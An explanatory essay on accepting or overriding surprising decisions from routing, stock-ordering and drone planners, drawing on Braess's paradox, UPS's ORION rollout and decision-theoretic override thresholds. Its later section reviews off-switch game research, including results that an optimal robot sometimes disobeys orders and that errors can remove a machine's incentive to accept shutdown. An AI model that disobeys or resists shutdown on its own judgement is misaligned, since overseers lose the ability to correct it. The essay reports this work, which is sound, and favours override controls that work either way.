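# Accepting or Challenging Unexpected AI Decisions in Routing, Logistics and Autonomous Planning

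## What does it mean to accept or to challenge an AI system's plan?

Ambulance services, warehouses and drone operators use software to choose routes, orders and flight plans. Some of this software learns from data, and some follows fixed rules or solves an optimisation problem. Both kinds sometimes produce a plan that the people working with the software would not have chosen and cannot immediately explain. They can carry out the plan or try to change it. Which is better depends on how often the software is right when it surprises them, what they know that is missing from its data, and how much time they have.

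Three invented cases show the range.

- A dispatcher in an ambulance control room has a cardiac call. The road through the town centre is the shortest way to the address, but her system sends the crew round by the ring road. She has about ten seconds before the ambulance reaches the junction where the two routes part.
- A stock manager at a medical warehouse is in the middle of a shortage of infusion fluid, and hospitals want more than he can ship. His ordering system recommends that he order nothing this week. Orders go to the supplier at five in the afternoon, so he has most of a working day to think about it.
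- A drone supervisor watches six aircraft that carry laboratory samples between hospitals. The software routes one of them through rain and gusting wind, although a calmer corridor lies open to the north. The aircraft will reach the bad weather in a few minutes, and the other five need watching too.

The planner is the software that proposes or carries out the plan. The dispatcher, the stock manager and the drone supervisor are operators. An affected person bears the consequences of a plan without running the system, like the patient waiting for the ambulance, the hospitals' patients and the residents under the flight path. The review window is the time from when an operator can first see a plan until nobody can change it any more. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards supervision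 during this window as the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

A planner starts with an objective, which is a number to minimize or maximize (such as minutes to reach the patient), and constraints that no plan may break, such as battery range or closed airspace. It uses data and forecasts about the world to search the plans that the constraints allow, and returns the best-scoring one it finds. A fact that is missing from the objective, constraints, data and forecasts has no effect on the plan.

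### Risky, counterintuitive and wrong plans

Risk and error call for different responses, so it helps to distinguish them, even though an operator might call any of the three plans "risky" or "wrong" and mean much the same thing.

A risky plan has a real chance of a seriously bad outcome, even if its average outcome is good. The drone's route looks risky because a gust could bring the aircraft down, but it could still be the best route available if the calm corridor carries some larger danger. A plan can also be risky without surprising anyone. For example, an ambulance crew that crosses a junction on a red light understands the risk it is taking.

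A counterintuitive plan is one that a competent operator would not have chosen and cannot immediately see the reason for. Whether a plan is counterintuitive therefore depends on both the plan and the person looking at it. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a distance between the plan that the software makes and the plan that the observer expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) expresses the same idea in terms of a plan's cost, which in routing can be travel time. Suppose a dispatcher expects a trip to take eight minutes through the centre and eleven by the ring road, but the planner's data include roadworks that bring the central route to fourteen. The ring road is the best choice in the planner's model, but in the dispatcher's model it takes three minutes longer than the best route,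 and that kind of excess makes the plan inexplicable to her.

The three minutes do not show whose model is more accurate. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from the observer's partial or inaccurate understanding of the planning model, and sometimes it does. But the roadworks may also have finished last night without anyone updating the data.

It is harder to say what makes a plan wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) draws a useful distinction, though for yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as loans. A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability from the applicant's recorded features and approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which reflects how much risk of error the lender will accept. The decision is "normatively correct"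 if it matches the fact, as when an approved applicant repays. It is "epistemically correct" if it matches the decision that the true probability, given those features, would warrant. The lender's decision can fail either standard because its model is only an estimate and its records may be faulty.

Routes and orders have many possible values, and their errors come in degrees, so the definitions apply only by analogy, though the analogy is still useful. If the traffic feed places the roadworks on the wrong street and the planner therefore avoids a clear road, the plan is wrong on the evidence, because correct data would have led to a different one. If the data are sound and the ring road is quicker on nine mornings out of ten in these conditions, choosing it is right on average, but on the tenth morning it is wrong here.

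That tenth morning can come about in two ways. A lorry may overturn on the ring road after the ambulance has passed the junction, in which case nobody could have chosen better. Or the lorry may have already overturned, and another crew may have just reported it by radio, while the traffic feed shows nothing. The dispatcher then has private information, meaning facts that the planner lacks. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise a similar ground for reversing a decision, which they call neglected overruling evidence. The dispatcher has a reason to act only in this second case. So a bad outcome does not by itself show that a plan was wrong, nor does a good outcome show that someone was right to change it.

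### Override, intervention, appeal and explanation

Accepting a plan means letting it go ahead as issued. Whether this takes any action depends on the system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the ambulance gets no route until the dispatcher confirms one. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. The drone flies on into the rain if its supervisor does nothing, so a supervisor busy with another aircraft has accepted the plan without considering it. The stock manager's role depends on a setting he may never have looked at. If the order goes out at five unless he changes it, he is on the loop, even if his job description says he approves orders.

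*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) takes a scheme from the literature on autonomous weapons that makes nearly the same distinction. Under "denied autonomy" a human controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy" humans monitor the system at all times and step in when required. Under "boxed autonomy", a human confines the system to certain limits in advance. A supervisor who sets a maximum wind speed before take-off exercises this last kind of control, which requires no attention during the flight.

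An operator overrides the planner by replacing or stopping its choice in a particular case. An override is mistaken if it replaces a better plan with a worse one.

Intervention is a related but more specific idea. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word for a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation takes over again. His example is the brake assistant in lorries. Cars that join a motorway close in front of a lorry can set off unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a fixed time and then restore it. An intervention differs from an emergency stop, which shuts the process down and may make restarting awkward, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system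 permanently.

For case-by-case decisions such as stock orders, Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand. The lowest is rejecting a single decision, so a one-off override counts as the simplest intervention, provided the planner carries on with the next case. The next level is adjusting the quantity or timing of one order, followed by changing the data or rules that affect it. At the higher levels, a user changes a setting to see what happens, sets rules for future cases, or manages side effects across several linked decisions. As an example of changing a setting, Herrmann suggests making a route planner avoid a certain road to find out whether rush-hour transport speeds up. He derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test it on users. Still, it seems plausible that a dispatcher with ten seconds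 can manage only the lowest levels, while a stock manager with a day can correct a forecast and rerun the calculation.

Interventions are supposed to be exceptions. If the stock manager corrects the same order every week, Herrmann thinks the organisation should consider changing the system permanently. The EDPS is stricter. Under its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm should not go into production until someone has dealt with the risks.

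Affected people rarely have any of these controls. The patient cannot redirect the ambulance, and may learn only weeks later that a shorter road existed. The patient or the family can usually appeal, which means asking someone to reconsider the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on how people might contest algorithmic decisions, separates internal review by the organisation from external review by an ombudsman, an independent regulator or a court. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a practical test for such a process, which is whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. An appeal that passes this test may change the rule for the next call, but it cannot give the patient back the lost minutes. Where plans repeat, affected people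 can sometimes act sooner, as when a resident under a daily drone route objects to tomorrow's flight.

An explanation is information about why the planner chose as it did. It changes nothing by itself, but it can support an override, an appeal or an investigation. Operators who face a surprising plan usually want a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this plan rather than that one?" In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan distinguish asking why a cancer-screening algorithm rated a patient high risk from asking why it rated the patient high risk rather than low or medium. The dispatcher's question is contrastive because she already has the town centre in mind.

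Outside parties, such as police officers investigating a crash or auditors checking a contractor, come later still and work from records. They need to know what the planner proposed, what the operator saw, and what the operator did. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should record and analyse every override, sample decision logs, and commission independent audits that cover the operators' role as well as the software. Such checks can lead to changes in the system or to a finding of fault, but they come too late to affect the plan in question.

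Operators can be too quick to accept an AI system's plan or too quick to reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation has not flagged. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes similar tendencies, blind acceptance and rejection on principle, and warns that they can lead human intervention to make an automated system's results worse. Herrmann uses "over-trust" and "under-trust" to mean trust above or below the system's actual reliability. By that definition, a single choice isn't enough to diagnose either fault. A dispatcher who follows the ring-road route without objecting may be complacent, or she may have seen it prove faster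 fifty times.

### Two meanings of contestability

Writers on AI use "contestability" for the general possibility of challenging a system's decisions, but they disagree about how much the word should cover.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises the broad sense, which comes from Alfrink and colleagues. They describe contestable systems as open and responsive to dispute throughout their lifecycle, with ongoing dialogue between the people who run them and the people subject to them. This sense covers human intervention during design, during use or after a decision, and they also list design features meant to make it possible.

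Two papers from 2026 use a much narrower concept of contestability. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that the subject of a decision can use as a basis for demanding its revocation. "Revocation" here includes a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure, but the account is limited to one past decision. It also assumes that the subject is a layperson and, for simplicity, that no human made the final choice. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise consider only how to get a decision reversed. Both papers examine how far explanations of a model's output can provide grounds for contesting a decision.

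Huang and Grote have good reason to narrow the term, because evidence that justifies using a model on a whole population may be of little help to someone challenging a single decision. A patient's family learns almost nothing about one ambulance from a table showing that the dispatch system cuts average response times. In Huang and Grote's account, the person affected also has to find the error, whereas developers and deploying organisations have to show that a model is reliable overall. Treating the two tasks as one could let an organisation answer a specific complaint with general statistics.

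The narrow sense fits an operator badly, though. The dispatcher is a trained professional, and the plan concerns somebody else. The ambulance has not yet turned, so there is no past decision to revoke. She may also have the final say, and Huang and Grote explicitly set such cases aside as needing separate treatment. Their standard of evidence is also a poor fit, because it requires only enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The dispatcher has no reviewer to call on within ten seconds, so her reason for doubting the route has no effect unless it is strong enough to change the route.

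Kluttz and colleagues come closer to the dispatcher's situation. They object to arrangements in which professionals passively receive a system's output and must go outside the system, through exceptions or appeals, to dispute it. In their view, a contestable system lets users question and shape its output as they work. Their main example is lawyers using software to sort documents for litigation, who have far more time than a dispatcher, and they describe contestable design as a research agenda rather than a settled set of techniques. Applying their argument to decisions made in seconds is therefore an inference, but the short review window seems to strengthen their point, since an appeal is no use to a dispatcher who must act before anyone could answer it.

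The broad sense also has a drawback, because a company could hold consultations while designing a dispatch system and call the result contestable even if the dispatcher's screen gives her no way to change a route. A system should therefore count as contestable only to the extent that people can challenge its decisions, get an answer, and have a decision changed if the challenge is sound. Much of what this requires can be done after the stock manager or the patient's family raises a challenge, but nearly all of what the dispatcher needs has to be in place before the call comes in, including the control that changes the route and her employer's permission to use it.

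## Why do some good plans look wrong?

A plan can seem counterintuitive for at least five reasons. Any of them could explain the stock manager's recommendation to order nothing during a shortage.

A good plan can look wrong to someone who is thinking about one warehouse and one week, because the planner may cover a whole group of warehouses for the next three months. Another warehouse may have a surplus that lorries will bring over on Monday. The planner may also have data that the person reviewing the plan lacks. For example, the supplier may have confirmed that a late delivery will arrive on Thursday, but sent the message only to the purchasing system.

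The planner may also have another objective. If it minimizes the cost of buying and storing stock, with only a small penalty for unfilled orders, its best-scoring plan may leave hospitals short. A constraint may be missing, such as a ten-day reserve that warehouse staff always keep but never entered in the system. The data may also be wrong. If someone recorded 400 bags of fluid as 400 cartons, the planner's stock figure will be many times the actual amount.

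A good plan can look bad to an operator because the system has a wider scope or better data than he does, whereas a different objective, a missing constraint or false data can produce a plan that really is bad. This division is rough. A three-month plan depends on forecasts that may be wrong, and a missing constraint does no harm on a day when the plan happens to satisfy it. The operator's own objective may be the worse one, for example if he prefers full shelves because nobody blames him for them. Still, each of these causes calls for a different check, even though the recommendation on his screen looks the same in every case.

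### When the quickest route for each driver slows everyone down

Scope can have a surprisingly large effect. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's journey longer, even though each driver picks the quickest route. Tittel works through a standard example in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*.

Every morning 4,000 drivers cross a region by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The northern route starts with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its narrow road. If 2,000 drivers take each route, everyone needs 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched to the other route would need 65.01 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

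Now the authorities open a link with a travel time of zero from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it can take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones, which takes 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes. Other drivers follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 use the link, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because a full narrow road and a wide road together take 85 minutes.

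A router that directed all 4,000 cars could keep them off the link and bring everyone back to 65 minutes. Plus, a mathematics magazine, notes that the paradox appears only when drivers choose their own best routes, not when a controller directs the traffic. But each driver would see an open road on the map and correctly conclude that taking it would save 25 minutes. The plan would look especially odd to people used to navigation apps, which, according to Tittel, look for the best route for each user separately.

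The arithmetic is kinder to a lone disobedient driver than one might expect. He delays the 2,000 others on the second narrow road by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total, and saves himself 25. Tittel writes that the average trip would get longer, but on his own figures it gets very slightly shorter. If x drivers use the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average trip in minutes is

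65 − x/800 + x²/800,000.

The average travel time is lowest, at about 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link. It returns to 65 minutes at 1,000 drivers and climbs to 80 as more join. More drivers will want to join because, even with 1,000 on the link, that route takes 50 minutes and the others take 70. One driver's override can do no harm, or even some good, even though trips would become much longer if overriding were a general habit. A driver who tries the link once and arrives early has learned little about whether drivers should be free to use it.

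The formula also shows that keeping everyone off the link does not quite give the lowest average trip time. The plan that does would give 500 drivers a 45-minute trip and the other 3,500 a 67.5-minute trip, which is longer than their trip before the link existed. Keeping the link empty makes the average trip about a third of a minute longer than under that plan, but leaves nobody worse off than before.

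How often real roads behave like this is less clear. Tittel's example is 42nd Street in New York, which the city's transportation commissioner closed for Earth Day in 1990. People expected gridlock, but traffic seemed to flow better than usual. One unusual day is weak evidence, since some drivers may have stayed at home. The argument also applies only when a router directs a large share of the traffic, and a town has too few ambulances to affect congestion. Scope matters in a small fleet for other reasons. A dispatch system might pass over the nearest ambulance because it is the only one left to cover a district, and a dispatcher looking at a single call could easily miss that.

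### The routes that UPS drivers could not use

UPS, the American parcel company, met most of these sources of surprise when it built ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), the software that sets the order of a delivery driver's stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) give an insider account in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. They wrote the paper for an operations research award and had every reason to present a success, but they openly report that the first version failed.

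Before ORION, UPS drivers roughly followed a "base route", a continuous path through all the streets of an area. Industrial engineers at the company drew it up and often left it in place for two years or more. Many of those streets had no deliveries on a typical day, so UPS taught drivers to adjust the path using their own judgement.

ORION's developers began with the travelling salesman problem with time windows, a textbook problem of finding the cheapest order in which to visit every stop while meeting promised delivery times. A typical driver had 140 to 160 stops, and exact methods took too long, so the developers wrote a search procedure that finds a good order quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Laboratory tests showed savings. Then a team followed the routes in a car, simulating service at each stop. After several months of tests and improvements, the team concluded that UPS's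 drivers could not use the routes. UPS stopped testing and gave the project 12 months to prove the idea or shut down.

Holland and colleagues found several reasons. The order of stops changed from day to day, but drivers relied on a regular pattern, for instance to avoid a school when its pupils were leaving. The software didn't account for how the loaders had filled the van, so drivers took longer to find each parcel. It scheduled some deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, although businesses expected them early and drivers were supposed to come then to collect parcels. The maps put some customers in the wrong place and gave very inaccurate travel times and distances.

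The routes were cheaper only in the model. In the terms used for the stock manager, the business hours were a missing constraint and the maps were false data. The loading problem was partly a fault in the objective, because the software counted time spent driving but not time spent searching the van, which costs UPS just as much per minute.

For the second attempt, the team took one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map, and built several versions of each day's route by hand to find out what made a route good. After about a century of deliveries, UPS had few written rules on the subject. There were heated disagreements, and progress stopped for a time. The team eventually decided to build the old base route into the calculation. From past deliveries they worked out a range of positions for each stop, so that a customer might come anywhere from third to tenth. The software then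 searched for the route with the lowest total of

travel and service cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for stops out of position.

If the route puts that customer twelfth, two places outside the range, the total goes up by twice the penalty that UPS has set for that customer. The limits are soft, so a route can break one if it saves enough elsewhere. The developers treated safety in a similar way. Left turns and zigzagging across a busy street are likely to cause accidents, so travel between two stops adds more to the total if it requires either.

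In October 2007, about ten months into the project, UPS's vice president for industrial engineering went on a test ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had spent years telling its drivers "to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

### What the drivers had missed

An example route in the paper suggests what he had seen. The driver's route went through two neighbourhoods twice each, while ORION's went through each of them once, took a more efficient path through a third, and was 30 miles shorter. It still kept some of the familiar order. UPS presumably chose a striking case. It estimates that the whole system saves 100 million miles a year across 55,000 drivers, or about seven miles per driver per working day.

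Some of the savings come from moves that look like mistakes. ORION may add a second visit to a neighbourhood close to the driver's main area to avoid a second trip to a distant one. It may also route a driver past parcels that are due on the same street. "Drivers hate that", Jack Levis, who championed the system at UPS, told Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*. He explained that making those stops in the morning can lose more time later in the day, and that drivers can't see this on a map because it does not show time. *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, in Transport Topics, describes a reporter's ride-along in July 2016 on which the route passed several houses because returning later was cheaper and stopping might have put other delivery times at risk.

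Few people at UPS believed at first that anyone could improve the existing routes. To persuade managers, the developers built a game. A player received a set of customers and delivery times and chose the stops one by one. After each choice, the computer worked out the best way to finish the route and displayed the total cost. The player could then undo the choice and try another. Managers competed against each other and against the system, and Holland and colleagues credit the game with making managers more open to better routes.

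The game, however, scored every route with the software's own costs and map, so it tested only whether people could search as well as a computer. It could not reveal a missing constraint or a wrong address, and the failed first version might have won it too. People found those faults when they drove the routes, and UPS later made every driver take two simulated rides in the van before having to follow ORION. Data problems returned in 2008, when UPS tried the system on a whole depot of about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania. Overall results improved only after staff corrected the company's records and maps and trained the drivers and managers.

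People who objected to ORION's routes were therefore right about the loading, the business customers and the maps, where UPS had to change the software or the data, but wrong to think that experienced drivers had little left to gain. The complaint that the order of the stops made no sense was sound in the first trial. It may well have been mistaken when it came from a driver passing three houses in 2016, since Holland and colleagues report that ORION's adjustments to the base route were better on average than the drivers' own.

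The paper acknowledges exceptions to the average. ORION misses things "that a human would easily notice", and some drivers can do better than it can. Researchers have also examined this possibility by studying drivers who leave the planned route. Transport Topics reported that UPS still encouraged drivers to use their judgement, for example by making an extra stop when they were ahead of schedule. Yet Levis told Chiappinelli that UPS measured drivers on whether they followed the solution or overrode the system. A driver with a good reason to leave the route might well hesitate under that measure.

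### ORION since 2016

In 2016 a UPS driver could study the route at a kiosk in the depot, and it did not change after the van left. UPS announced in January 2020 that ORION, which by then covered more than 66,000 routes in the United States, Canada and Europe, would recalculate routes during the day as traffic, collections and orders changed. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, later reported that 97% of the vans on ORION used the new version. A new route may now reflect a traffic jam or a collection that the driver has not heard about, so differences between the system's data and the driver's probably cause more of the surprises than they used to. The driver also has less time to examine each change.

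UPS's June 2026 press release, *Proof Over Promises*, describes AI "across planning, routing and execution" but does not mention ORION by name. Meanwhile, UPS has kept correcting its data. When a loader puts a parcel in the wrong van, someone has to drive it back to the depot and send it out again. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The tiny RFID chip has revolutionized how UPS ships packages* (2026) reports that radio tags now alert staff to the error as it happens. UPS says the tags have cut these misloads by 70%.

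An operator rarely knows why a surprising plan looks wrong. Asking a specific question is more likely to reveal the reason than making a general complaint.

| Source of surprise | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Wider scope | If I do it my way, what gets worse later in the day or for someone else? |
| Other data | What information went into this plan that I cannot see? |
| Another objective | What is the planner minimizing, and what do I care about that has no price in it? |
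| Missing constraint | What would go wrong if someone carried out this plan exactly as written? |
| False data | Which recorded fact does this plan depend on most, and who can check it now? |

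## When does an override do more good than harm?

Even when an operator asks the right question about a surprising plan, she often ends up with a suspicion rather than an answer. How strong that suspicion must be before she acts on it depends on how much harm she would do by overriding a good plan or accepting a bad one.

Take the dispatcher who doubts the ring road, with invented numbers. If the plan is wrong, following it gets the ambulance to the patient 20 minutes later than the road through the centre would. If the plan is right, overriding it costs 4 minutes. Call these losses L1 and L2, and let q be the probability that the plan is wrong. Following the plan loses q × L1 on average, and overriding it loses (1 − q) × L2. Overriding is therefore better when

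q > L2/(L1 + L2).

Here the dispatcher should override if the chance that the plan is wrong is above 4/24, or one in six. She should therefore override even if she is 80% sure that the planner is right, because a mistake about the ring road does five times as much harm as a mistake about the centre. If the two losses were swapped, she would need to be more than five-sixths sure that the plan was wrong.

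Minutes of delay only approximate harm. If even a four-minute delay would kill the patient, the two mistakes are almost equally bad and the threshold rises towards one half. The rule also compares average losses, and some people would give extra weight to the worst outcome.

Taking control can itself cause a loss. For example, a drone supervisor who steers one aircraft by hand stops watching the other five. If taking control adds a loss s, the threshold becomes (L2 + s)/(L1 + L2), so an added loss equivalent to two minutes would raise it from one in six to one in four. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a similar ratio from the losses caused by passing control between a person and a machine, but its threshold applies to the person's inclination to step in, not to the probability that the machine is wrong.

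### When is it worth checking every plan?

An ambulance service has to decide in advance which plans its dispatchers should review. The average value of reviewing a plan is

p·d·L1 − (1 − p)·f·L2 − c.

Here p is the share of plans that are wrong, d is the share of wrong plans that operators catch, f is the share of right plans that they reject, and c is the delay that the check causes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of plans are wrong, and that dispatchers catch 60% of the wrong plans but also reject 20% of the right ones. Each check takes half a minute. A warning sign, such as an old traffic reading, flags 100 of every 1,000 plans, and 20 of those 100 are wrong.

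| | 100 flagged calls | 900 other calls | All 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Minutes saved by catching wrong plans | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Minutes lost by rejecting right plans | 64 | 696 | 760 |
| Minutes lost to the checks | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Net effect in minutes | +126 | −786 | −660 |

Reviewing every plan loses 0.66 minutes per call, while reviewing only the flagged plans gains 1.26 minutes per flagged call. With these dispatchers, review breaks even when about one plan in ten is wrong. Even if checks were instant, reviewing every plan would still lose 160 minutes. There are 19 right plans for every wrong one, so a modest rate of mistaken overrides cancels out all the time the dispatchers save.

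Those mistakes are easy to leave out of the calculation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when to check figures that software has read from documents. A check is worthwhile if the chance of a misreading exceeds the chance that an error remains after review plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. The rule has no separate term for correct readings that a reviewer spoils, although the paper notes that a practical model may need to allow for them. In the ambulance example, leaving out the rejected right plans would turn the loss of 0.66 minutes per call into an apparent gain of 0.1 minutes.

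Flagging also has a drawback, because 30 of the 50 wrong plans go ahead without review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the effect of missed errors in a simulation of American food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when staff also carried out ordinary reviews. Flagging cannot reveal the kinds of error that the AI is unable to detect. An ambulance service could look for those by checking a random sample of unflagged calls afterwards, when a check delays nobody.

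### How much is surprise worth?

A surprising plan is more likely to be wrong than an ordinary one, but often not by enough to justify an override. Suppose that 90% of wrong plans surprise the dispatcher, and so do 30% of right ones, because the planner often has a good reason that she cannot see. Of 1,000 plans, 45 are then both surprising and wrong, and 285 are surprising and right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surprising plan is wrong is

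45/(45 + 285) = 13.6%.

That is almost three times the original 5%, but still below the threshold of one in six. Reaching the threshold would require surprise to be 3.8 times as common among wrong plans as among right ones, and here it is only three times as common.

Surprise can still be a good reason to check. A wrong-plan rate of 13.6% is above the break-even rate for review, so spending half a minute checking each surprising plan would gain about 0.45 minutes on average. This assumes the dispatcher still rejects only 20% of the right plans. If she rejects more than about a third of them because they look odd, the checks do more harm than good.

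A dispatcher's surprise also becomes a better sign of a wrong plan as she gains experience. Once she has learned why the planner often chooses the ring road, fewer good plans will surprise her. If only 5% of right plans surprise her, but 90% of wrong ones still do, a surprising plan is wrong almost half the time. Her surprise would then justify an override, which it did not when she was new to the system.

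Private information can justify an override much sooner. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the formula, however accurate it usually is. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, there is little doubt that it has happened, and its effect on his evening is obvious.

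The radio report of the overturned lorry is the dispatcher's equivalent of the broken leg. Suppose that such a report is 30 times as likely when the plan is wrong as when it is right, whether or not the plan is surprising. The report then raises the odds that a surprising plan is wrong from 45:285 to 1,350:285, a probability of about 83%.

People can easily mistake a hunch for a "broken leg", a decisive new fact that the formula doesn't take into account. In the 1996 preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts 136 studies that compared informal judgement with statistical prediction. Informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. These studies don't quite test someone who follows the formula except when she learns a decisive new fact, but they are a good reason to ask what fact justifies an override.

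The fact must also be new to the planner. If a camera shows the dispatcher heavy traffic that the traffic feed has already reported, she should not count it again. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this kind of error, called correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as independent. It also distinguishes the value of an AI's information on its own from its value when combined with what the person knows. A more accurate planner may add little if it has only learned what the operator already knew.

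Partly following a planner's recommendation can be worse than either following it fully or overriding it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people often combine their own judgement with an algorithm's recommendation. They rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable. A stock manager who would have ordered 1,000 bags might respond to a recommendation of zero by ordering 500. If he knows, and the planner doesn't, that Thursday's delivery has been cancelled, 500 is too few, but if he has no information beyond the planner's, he probably shouldn't order any.

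### When should the machine defer?

Computer scientists have studied the reverse question of when a machine should leave a decision to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much she would value an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. They prove that if she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.

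In the ambulance example, suppose a plan has a 95% chance of saving 4 minutes and a 5% chance of losing 20. If the planner acts at once, the plan saves 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 2.8 minutes on average. If it waits for a dispatcher who stops every bad plan and no good ones, the average saving is 3.8 minutes. The review formula gives the same one-minute gain when d is 1 and both f and c are zero, so the theorem applies to a reviewer who makes no mistakes and takes no time.

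Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The robot's reason to wait for her decision then depends on how its uncertainty compares with her unreliability. In their extreme example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it makes worse choices when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The harm from this excess uncertainty grows with the number of options, and a route planner has many options to choose from.

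*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to infer what the human wants, then decides whether to obey the latest one. Unless the human is perfectly rational, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys, because it can serve the human's interests better that way.

That result assumes the robot's model includes everything she cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of those things could do worse than one that obeyed every order, while unnecessary features in the model did no lasting harm. The first version of ORION had a similar gap because it ignored the time drivers spent searching the van.

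Milli and colleagues propose a way to test whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is incomplete. The robot obeys the person's first ten orders and, after each one, estimates which preferences best explain that order alone. If those preferences would often lead it to choose something other than what the person ordered, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

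In both papers, the human has information that the machine lacks, but a planner may also have information that the operator lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) allows for private information on both sides. If one side has all of the other's information, it can make the decision alone without any loss. The dispatcher and her planner usually each have information that the other lacks, because she has the radio and it has the traffic feed.

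Garber and colleagues illustrate that situation with an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows only which system its deletion code was written for, and each is equally likely. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5.

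If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve when she has the new operating system and refuse when she has the old one, which earns an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 under the best policy, in which the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant should therefore ask when a mistake would be serious, just as the ambulance service should review only some of its plans. Sometimes the assistant should ask less often when the person has more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant asks less often when she knows exactly which version she has.

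These proofs depend on assumptions that real planners often break. Garber and colleagues assume that the person and the machine want the same outcome, which is untrue of a stock planner that mainly minimizes storage costs. They also assume that asking the person carries no penalty, and they note that Freedman and Gleave had shown the original result depends on this. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine which learns a person's values will shut down when it should, but only under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what she has observed. That last condition fails when a dispatcher has just heard a radio report that the machine doesn't know about.

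In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that a machine may not value learning, or may doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. This suggests giving dispatchers an override control that works whether or not the planner's calculations favour it.

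### Measuring whether people rely on a planner well

An organisation can use the review formula only if it knows how well its operators tell good plans from bad ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the traditional measure, which counts accepting an incorrect recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting a correct one as under-reliance. By that standard, a dispatcher who accepts a well-supported route has over-relied on the planner if the route turns out badly, even if nobody could have predicted it.

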